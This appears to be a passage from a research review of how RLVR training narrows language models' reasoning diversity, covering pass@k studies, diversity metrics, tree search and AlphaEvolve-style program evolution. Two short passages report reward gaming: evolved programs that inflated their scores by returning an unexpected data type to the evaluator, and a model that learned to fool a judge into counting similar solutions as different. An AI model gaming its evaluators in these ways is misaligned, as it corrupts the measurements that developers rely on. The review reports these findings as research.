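Zhou and Li then asked whether the model no longer started the missing solutions or could no longer finish them. They grouped solutions by opening (the first number and operation, such as "4 ×"). The chance of solving a problem through a given opening is the chance of choosing that opening multiplied by the chance of finishing correctly from there.

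The first measurement compared how likely early and late checkpoints were to generate the same valid solutions. In the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 in the opening, meaning the tokens before the first operation, and by 0.28 afterwards. On average, a token in the opening became about 90 times less likely, compared with 1.3 times for a later token. The drop per token was 16 times as large in the opening as afterwards in the PPO run, and 11 times as large in the GRPO run. The opening is only about two tokens long, which limits its share of the total drop in the PPO run to roughly three quarters.

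Some initially rare tokens became much less likely. At matched points just before an operation in the PPO run, the probability of division fell from 9.4% to 2.5% and that of multiplication from 0.6% to 0.1%, while addition stayed at about 82%. Subtraction started slightly less likely than division but rose from 8.8% to 15.6%, so a low starting probability does not always lead to suppression.

Next, Zhou and Li supplied an opening by adding a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" to the model's response, and counted how often the model then reached a valid solution that used it. For the late PPO checkpoint, the rate rose from 1.8% without the phrase to 21.2% with it. Some of that increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to choose the opening. But random arithmetic from the same openings would succeed only 7.0% of the time, and the step-50 checkpoint succeeded 11.3% of the time. The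 model had become better at finishing these solutions while starting them less often. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening raised the late checkpoint's rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

The clearest cases are 28 openings that the PPO model used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 rollouts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the step-275 checkpoint finished correctly 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 checkpoint. For a broader set of 276 unused openings on other problems, the rate was only 8.7%. The model seems to still be able to complete solutions it once used regularly, but solutions that were always rare are harder to recover.

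Zhou and Li attribute about 66% of the increase in the PPO model's success rate to better execution after the opening and 34% to changes in which openings it chose. In principle, then, a model could keep much of the gain while going back to a wider range of openings.

### Recovering the lost openings

Zhou and Li tried several ways of doing this with the late PPO checkpoint. They used 100 problems and 64 rollouts per problem:

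| Method | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Asking for a different valid method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Forcing a different first operation | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Mixing in the early checkpoint's token scores during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Blending late layers with the early checkpoint | 30.5% | 15.2% |
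| Taking half the rollouts from each checkpoint | 16.1% | 21.1% |

The blend averages the late model's weights in layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50 and leaves its other layers unchanged. It raised coverage by 37% with no sign of lower accuracy. The small rise in pass@1 could be due to chance. Taking half the rollouts from the early checkpoint recovered the most solutions, but many more attempts failed. That may be acceptable when an outside check can pick out the successes. Both methods require developers to have kept an early checkpoint.

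When no early checkpoint is available, a search can divide its rollouts among different openings. With the same token budget, spreading attempts over all the workable openings found about 8 percentage points more of the solutions than ordinary resampling. At step 50, before the model's range of solutions had narrowed, spreading attempts brought no benefit. The method needs a list of workable openings, which a program can supply for Countdown but not for an open research question.

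### Larger models and other training sequences

For ordinary mathematics problems, nobody can list every solution, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each rollout as a stand-in for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by SimpleRL, a public RLVR recipe, on six tests:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of the first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
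| 7B, SimpleRL | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| 14B, base | 37.7% | 77.4% | 1.21 |
| 14B, SimpleRL | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.71 |

The models' first calculations became much less varied, while pass@64 barely changed. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, but on grade-school problems the entropy among correct rollouts alone fell by about two thirds for both model sizes.

One of those problems gives the number of cookies left after a baker made 15 too many and dropped five, and asks how many the baker made the year before. A solver can work backwards from the final 110 cookies or write an equation in x. The 7B base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct rollouts. The SimpleRL version never did in 64 rollouts, and used the equation in 53. Both models solve the problem easily, so pass@64 is 100% for each and does not reflect the loss of the backward method.

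The trained 7B model could still use many first calculations that it no longer chose. When Zhou and Li gave it first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not produced in 64 rollouts, it reached a correct answer 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% on contest problems. But long solutions leave more room for later errors. In a separate Countdown test, the late model's advantage in finishing solutions shrank as more of the calculation remained.

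Some training sequences kept most of the variety they started with. In Olmo 3, whose training stages Karouzos and colleagues followed, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8% over preference training and RLVR, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. Reinforcement learning on a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning also raised accuracy with little change in entropy. These comparisons cannot show that the order of the stages was responsible, because the recipes also differ in their data and other settings. The comparisons also start after the first round of imitation, which had already removed much of Olmo 3's diversity in Karouzos and colleagues' measurements.

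Zhou and Li tested imitation more directly by fine-tuning the starting model of the GRPO run on worked Countdown solutions. Coverage was 47.1% with one solution per training problem and 76.6% with eight. A version trained on up to four solutions per problem was less accurate on a single attempt than the late GRPO checkpoint (33.3% pass@1 compared with 42.9%) but had far more ways to succeed (70.9% coverage compared with 26.8%). When Zhou and Li trained this version with GRPO for another 500 steps, the entropy of its responses fell, averaging 0.085 over the last hundred steps, so a varied starting point did not prevent the model from narrowing again.

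## What falling pass@k shows about lost reasoning

Researchers usually look for lost reasoning by comparing pass@k before and after training, because few tasks let them list every valid solution, as Countdown does. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem, training has probably made some correct reasoning too rare to find. Yue and colleagues reported this result for many open models in April 2025, and researchers still disagree about what it means.

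### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They sampled 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics questions with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32B base model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's, a difference of roughly 24 problems.

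Yue and colleagues' pass@k results leave out many improbable lines of reasoning because the sampling settings exclude them. Both models ran at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 95%. If a step has two candidates, at 90% and 10%, this temperature cuts the weaker one to 2.5%, and nucleus sampling then removes it. Yue and colleagues chose 0.6 because both models did well at that temperature, while the base model became less coherent above 1.0.

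They also trained a 7B model themselves, using GRPO. The table follows it on 821 contest problems that it had not trained on, from a collection called Omni-MATH, and on MATH500, an easier standard test:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
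| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell very little. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when pass@1 was barely rising. Training also doesn't always leave pass@256 below the base model's. Of six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three ended slightly above it on the Omni-MATH problems.

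Yue and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They base this partly on which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in up to 1,024 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model missed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had missed.

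The other piece of evidence is perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token)).

Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems. The base model assigned the trained model's responses perplexities as low as those of its own more predictable responses. This is weak evidence that the base model could already produce the reasoning, because perplexity averages over every token. In a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.30, replacing one ordinary token with a one-in-a-million token raises the perplexity only to about 1.32. A response could therefore depend on an idea that the base model would almost never produce and still have a typical perplexity.

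Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, gave a different result. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. So the base model's pass@k doesn't limit what a model of that size can learn, although here the new reasoning came from the stronger model.

### Problems lost and gained

An overall score can hide gains behind larger losses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the two separately, using between 1,024 and 16,384 rollouts per problem. They treat all reasoning that reaches the same answer as one solution, so their counts are in effect counts of problems:

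| Trained model | Solved before and after | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |

Every model in the table lost more problems than it gained, but none lost more than 7% of the problems it could solve before training. Some of these changes are noise. A model that solves a problem about once in 8,000 attempts may solve it in one sample and not in the next, even if training changed nothing. Noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could easily explain 23 against 16.

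Wu and colleagues also trained one 7B model twice on the same mathematics problems, once by imitating worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning on answers. Over six tests with 256 attempts per problem, imitation gained 101 problems and lost 50, while reinforcement learning gained 48 and lost 112. The worked solutions gave the imitating model information that the other model never received, so the comparison is not enough to support their conclusion that the losses come from the reinforcement-learning objective itself. Dang and colleagues found that imitation can also narrow a model.

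Wu and colleagues examined unfamiliar reasoning more directly by measuring the probability that ProRL and its starting model assigned to reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On olympiad problems that ProRL could no longer solve, perplexity on Claude's reasoning rose from 1.51 to 1.83 after training, which means that this style of reasoning had become less probable. On olympiad problems that ProRL had become able to solve, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. They note that differences in format account for part of the effect.

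### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct answer however the model reached it, and lucky guesses matter more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts, and a 99.97% chance within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83.3%. The difference is three problems, and a model that has stopped guessing could lose that many without losing any valid reasoning.

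*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, using an 8B model to judge each piece of reasoning several times.

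The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when scored by CoT-Pass@K, at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

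Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why RLVR should favour sound reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share c of the rollouts is sound. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound rollouts an average advantage of

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is always positive, so sound reasoning becomes more common on the training problems. But the theorem treats sound reasoning as a single category. It still holds if a familiar method gains a great deal of probability and an unusual valid one loses most of what it had.

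Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where guesses are most likely to matter:

| Test | Base model: problems with sound reasoning | Trained model: problems with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

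The base model's rare successes therefore usually included at least one sound solution. The AIME numbers are tiny, though. They also come from a 7B model, while Wen and colleagues studied a 32B model with much heavier training, so both findings could be right.

Reasoning is also hard to judge. Yue and colleagues reproduce a response from the base model as an example of correct reasoning on AIME 2024. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, total items owned − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900, where x is the number of residents who own all four. It then adds the items up to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73. A strict judge would reject this response for its arithmetic, although a search for valid reasoning should keep its method.

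The 8B judge could also have favoured the trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is probably closer in style to DAPO-Qwen-32B's long, explicit solutions than to a base model's rougher ones. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts on hard problems by hand and got similar results under three rules for combining repeated verdicts. The bias would therefore have to be consistent to explain the whole gap.

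Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming tests, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions at large k there too. Lucky answers inflate the base models' lead on AIME and may account for all of it, but they do not explain the overall pattern.

### When the more capable model loses

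A trained model can also score below its base model at large k because its attempts resemble each other. Suppose the trained model settles on one approach to each problem, and that approach works every time on 70% of problems and never on the rest. The base model varies its approach and solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. The trained model scores 70% however many attempts it gets, while the base model scores 2% with one attempt and 99.4% with 256. Few people would call the base model the better reasoner, even though it solves more problems when it gets many attempts and an outside check can pick out the correct ones.

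Yue and colleagues tested part of this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so too little randomness in individual tokens is only part of the cause. As the Countdown experiments showed, a model can stop producing an opening even when it could still finish the solution from there, and a higher temperature does little to bring the opening back.

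A lower pass@k thus shows that the trained model solves fewer problems in k ordinary samples, but not that it has lost the ability to solve the ones it now misses. A search that relies on sampling will miss them either way, but restoring a lost ability would require new training, while bringing out an unused one might require only a different prompt.

### The overtraining account

In their study of diversity collapse, Chen and colleagues argue that the fall comes from training too long on problems the model already solves. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p changes pass@k at the rate

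d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with the per-sample success rate p is 256 when p is zero and close to zero once p reaches a few per cent. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the observed success rate is 1/8, and a problem whose true rate is 1/8 has a pass@256 of almost 100%. Chen and colleagues conclude that only problems with no success in eight rollouts can still raise pass@256, and by this standard most RLVR updates are overtraining.

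The step from one success to a saturated problem is weak, because eight rollouts say little about the true rate:

| True success rate | Pass@256 | Value of k(1 − p)^(k−1) | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% | 198 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 72% | 71 | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 20 | 8% |
| 5% | over 99.99% | 0.0005 | 34% |
| 12.5% | practically 100% | practically 0 | 66% |

If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has about a 4% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is still only 72%. Such problems may be common in a hard training set. Suppose the model solves 900 problems 0.5% of the time and another 100 problems 12.5% of the time. After eight attempts at each, about 74 problems will have exactly one success, and 35 of those will come from the harder group. Dropping them would discard much of what the model could still learn.

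The formula also explains only why updates on solved problems bring no benefit at large k, not why they do harm, since raising a model's success rate on one problem cannot lower its pass@256 on that problem. The updates must do harm by lowering success rates on other problems through the model's shared weights, and only experiments can show by how much.

In Chen and colleagues' main run, the first five epochs raised pass@1 on two hard tests by about 11 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points, from 79.7% to 75.2%. Epochs 5 to 20 lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points. This later loss fits the account well because pass@1 barely changed over the same epochs. However, stopping after epoch 5 would have avoided only about half of the total loss in pass@256.

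Like Wu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. They take the gains as evidence that RLVR does teach new reasoning, which the larger losses hide.

But most of the gained problems were solved only once in 256 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems were solved five or more times after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had been solved that often before it. If training had changed nothing, the counts of 3 and 32 should have been about equal, so this run gives strong evidence of lost problems and only weak evidence of new ones.

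In a more telling experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests they report. Pass@256 tended to fall when they updated only on problems that the model already solved more often.

The gain cannot have come from rewarding a newly found solution, because these groups of rollouts contained no successes. Each update only made wrong attempts less likely. The probability taken from a common mistake has to go somewhere, and some of it evidently went to correct reasoning that had been too rare to appear. (GRPO ignores such groups, so Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1.)

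Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, turns this into a training rule. It first treats every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates that distribution using the eight rollouts, and averages k(1 − p)^(k−1) over the result. This average is the problem's weight in training. With k set to 16, a problem with no successes gets 67% of the total weight, one success gets 23%, two get 7% and three get 2%. The software skips problems with four or more. Problems with a single success still count, which partly repairs the weak step in the argument. The method also cuts the weight of correct rollouts to 30%.

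The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on two hard tests. Ordinary training here means RLVR that also gives less weight to correct rollouts but uses every problem:

| Version | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| Ordinary training, 20 epochs | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| Ordinary training, 5 epochs | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

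The gated model kept the base model's pass@256 and most of the gain in pass@1. Stopping after five epochs did nearly as well and is much simpler. These are single runs with one 7B model, but they suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. They show little expansion, since the gated model only matched the base model at k = 256 on these tests. It did gain ten points, or three problems, on AIME 2025.

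### Training that adds solutions

Making familiar steps more reliable can let a model produce solutions it would almost never have found before. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing one complete proof. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the proof in about 36% of its attempts. The base model could already do every step, but it was very unlikely to produce the whole proof in any realistic number of attempts.

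The few clear gains that Wu and colleagues found came from puzzles made of many small moves, such as colouring a graph of 20 vertices so that no two neighbours share a colour. The starting model could handle the parts but seldom combined them correctly. In other cases, the model could already solve the problem and learned to give its answer in the required format.

Reports on long training are mixed. ProRL combined an unusually long run with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the penalty's reference model. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported higher pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. Wu and colleagues, however, counted a small net loss for models from the same family. These two results come from different problems, so training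 may have helped in programming while slightly reducing performance elsewhere.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest expansion to date. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every rollout fails, and the paper's method addresses this. It first draws 256 rollouts per problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the original model learns to imitate them. GRPO then trains the model on problems of suitable difficulty, and the cycle runs three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three tests, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

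The teacher's solutions are an obvious source of new reasoning, so this gain is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can discover alone. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge contest mathematics, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt. It may have run out of space or given its answers in the wrong format, in which case some of the improvement came from fixing that. The method does show that a few dozen worked solutions, placed where the model fails, may be enough to produce rewards on problems that previously gave none.

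### How far the results extend to larger models

None of these comparisons used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025, has 671 billion, although it uses only 37 billion for any one token. Developers of the strongest commercial models usually do not release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot run the same test on those models.

The existing results give no reliable trend to extrapolate. In Wu and colleagues' counts, the 14B models lost far fewer problems than the 1.5B model, but the models were also trained differently. Yue and colleagues still found a 9-point gap at 32B. A stronger base model might start with more ways to solve each problem correctly, and so have more to lose, or it might already solve so many problems that losses would appear only on much harder tests.

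### Problems that stay solved while methods disappear

Correct reasoning can also become rarer without any fall in pass@k. In the earlier example of gradient training without a KL penalty, the probability of a common correct method rose from 30% to 98.2%, while that of a rare one fell from 3% to 0.8%. Pass@16 would rise from 99.8% to almost 100%, but the chance that sixteen attempts include the rare method would fall from 39% to 12%.

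*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on real problems. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. GPT-5.2 sorted the correct solutions into approaches. Its judgements matched human labels on 85% of 80 test pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

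They then trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with DIVER, a method that also rewards variety. The version of DIVER in the table rewards differences in wording:

| Model | Pass@32 | Approaches per 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| 3B, GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| 3B, DIVER | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| 7B, base | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| 7B, DIVER | 72.2% | 1.52 |

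Pass@32 rose in every case while the number of approaches fell. The approach counts include only correct solutions, so they do not fall merely because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. But the two columns come from different problems. The approach counts use problems that have at least three workable approaches and for which every version of the 3B model could produce 16 correct solutions, so they leave out hard problems, where a rare approach would matter most.

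DIVER preserved the variety it rewarded, but about 81% of its increase in varied wording came from solutions that shared an approach. Common measures of diversity also fail to separate differences in wording from differences in approach. In one example, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic, with slightly different algebra, while a third used another method in similar notation. Measures of word overlap and of similarity in meaning both scored the two discriminant solutions as more different from each other than solutions that used different methods.

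The entropy of final answers is no better at measuring lost methods. Wu and colleagues found that it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 in ProRL, even though the entropy of individual tokens rose. They interpret this as a collapse onto fewer solutions. But each of these problems has one right answer, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so the answers would have become less varied even if the model had kept every valid method.

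Lee and colleagues found that using varied approaches helps when a model can carry them out. With a fixed number of attempts, sets that covered more approaches did better under majority voting, selection by a scorer and pass@k. They then tried to train for variety by having a second language model, the judge, group the correct rollouts and rewarding those in small groups more. The number of approaches, as measured by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, fell to between 1.43 and 1.50, below the 1.79 that GRPO reached without a reward for variety. The judge's groupings showed a much smaller decline, because the model had learned to write solutions that the judge counted as different.

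## Search decided by an outside check

A search can keep lines of reasoning that its model rates as unlikely if it uses the model's ratings only to choose what to try first, and uses an outside check to choose what to keep. Programs that play board games have used a version of this method for a decade, since the rules of the game determine who has won.

### How tree search treats an unlikely move

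AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, and its successors look ahead by building a tree of possible moves. A neural network gives each move a prior P, its estimate of how likely the move is to be chosen. The search then runs many simulations. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

*Diversifying AI* (2023) gives this rule for AlphaZero, a later program that also plays chess. Q is the average result of the simulations that have already tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move. The second term is a bonus, scaled by c, for moves the search has rarely tried.

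With c = 1, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.1 after a million. Suppose the search rates the familiar move at 0.5 and gives untried moves a provisional 0.4. The unlikely move then gets its first visit after about a million visits to the position. If it turns out to be worth 0.6, nearly all later visits go to it, because its bonus shrinks with each visit and the choice comes to depend mainly on average results. A low prior therefore only delays a move, whereas beam search permanently deletes a low-ranked branch.

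The delay can still be very long. A prior ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many visits to produce the same bonus. Random sampling would try the move much sooner, since a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an even chance of being picked within about 6,900 draws.

The first visit also has to go well. One visit halves the bonus, so if the move's strength shows only several moves later and the first result is just 0.4, the search won't try the move again until the position has had about four million visits. A line that needs two such moves is even harder to find, because the search must visit the position after the first move about a million times before it tries the second. AlphaZero reduces the delay a little by increasing c slowly during the search. If c reached 5, the bonus after a million visits would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

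### Two improbable moves in 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Move 37 helped it win game two. Google's account after the match put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy network was first trained to predict the moves of human experts, so it presumably gave the move a very low prior probability too, but the search evidently rated the resulting positions highly enough to overcome that.

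Lee's move 78 in game four had the same estimated chance of being played, and this time AlphaGo lost. Commentators suspected that AlphaGo had no answer ready because its search had spent little or no time on a move that looked so unlikely. beSUCCESS quotes a broader explanation from David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. He said that AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, so its developers could not easily find the gaps in its knowledge through internal tests alone.

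The rules of Go did not help here, because they determine the winner only when the game ends. During play, AlphaGo relied partly on a value network, which predicts the winner from an unfinished position. The network learned from games the policy played against itself, where positions following a move the policy almost never makes would be rare. Its predictions were therefore probably least reliable in the lines the search visited least. The outside check could correct AlphaGo's preferences only on lines AlphaGo had played, much as RLVR can reward only the correct solutions that appear among the rollouts.

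### Evolving programs against an outside score

In some research problems, every candidate solution can be scored exactly as soon as it is complete. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs for such a problem. It repeatedly picks a few, has a language model propose changes, runs the new versions and adds the best to the population. The score comes from an evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as a fixed piece of code that runs a program and gives it a number. The language model's confidence in a program does not affect its score.

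If AlphaEvolve kept only the top scorers, descendants of one early leader could soon fill the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that prevent this. An island model keeps several populations apart, so a leader in one cannot crowd out the others. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind. If the best short program scores 90 and the best long one scores 70, a single ranking might delete the long one. MAP-Elites keeps it until a better long program appears, which gives the language model time to improve it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, also uses islands.

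These techniques preserve programs that score badly at first, and unusual approaches often need that protection. But length and complexity are weak indicators of a program's underlying approach, so two programs in different groups may use the same idea.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns the first autocorrelation inequality, a problem about sets that avoid repeated additive patterns. The task is to find a non-negative function f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 that makes

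(peak of f convolved with itself) / (integral of f)²

as small as possible. Any valid function proves an upper bound on a mathematical constant, and anyone can confirm the bound by computing the ratio. The best human bound was 1.50973. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053 and, about six months later, to 1.50317.

A record like this can come from an ordinary line of reasoning. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than having the language model write the object itself. For a related inequality, the resulting function had 50,000 steps. A model would be unlikely to write the numbers defining it directly, but the program that found them might use standard optimisation methods.

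The score also has to be exact, because a search that accepts unusual candidates will also keep those that exploit a bug in the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the system sometimes found programs that falsely raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data to the evaluator.

### Training on a single problem

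AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead train the model while it works on one problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can settle on safe approaches. But a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore maximises

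J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how much the best attempts count.

Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.8, while a risky one scores 1.0 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest. The safe approach has the higher average reward, 0.8 versus 0.1. But with β = 20, J is 16 for the safe approach and 17.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training because a large β made training unstable early on and a small one left too little signal later.

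It also uses a rule like AlphaGo's to pick earlier solutions as starting points for new attempts. Here Q is the best result reached from a solution, not the average, and P depends on the solution's rank by score, not on the probability the model assigns it. If ten attempts from one solution score 0.2 nine times and 0.9 once, their average is 0.27, so averaging would favor a solution that always leads to 0.5, while taking the maximum favors the first. Taking the maximum only makes sense with an exact score, because Dalal and colleagues' analysis of noisy scores implies that under a fallible scorer, the top score often goes to the candidate whose score was raised most by error.

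Each run used 25,600 attempts by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and cost about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model:

| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
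| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531.5 | not tested | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |

The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two halves so that the differences between their members are spread as evenly as possible. TTT-Discover found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95. Independent attempts with the newer model also beat AlphaEvolve and account for more than a third of TTT-Discover's lead. An exact score and many attempts were enough to improve on the record, even without protecting unusual lines of reasoning.

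Training made a much larger difference in the TriMul contest, which asks for fast code for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. TTT-Discover's program ran more than four times as fast as the best independent attempt and twice as fast as the best human entry. But the contest's organisers reviewed the program and found that its strategy was similar to that of the best human solutions, only better executed. So even a large improvement on a human record is weak evidence of an unusual idea.

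*CURIO* (2026) argues that strong rewards for high scores narrow a search by concentrating the model on whichever construction is currently ahead. Its method adds a reward for curiosity, and on the minimum overlap and circle packing problems, its programs were more varied in structure than TTT-Discover's at every stage shown. The paper cautions that long programs can differ on the surface without using different strategies.

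### The proofs of late 2026

The strongest evidence that trained models can reach unfamiliar valid arguments comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, which *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts as 372 families of results. A proof is either valid or invalid, so it can't earn a partial score as an AlphaEvolve program can. For many of these proofs, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

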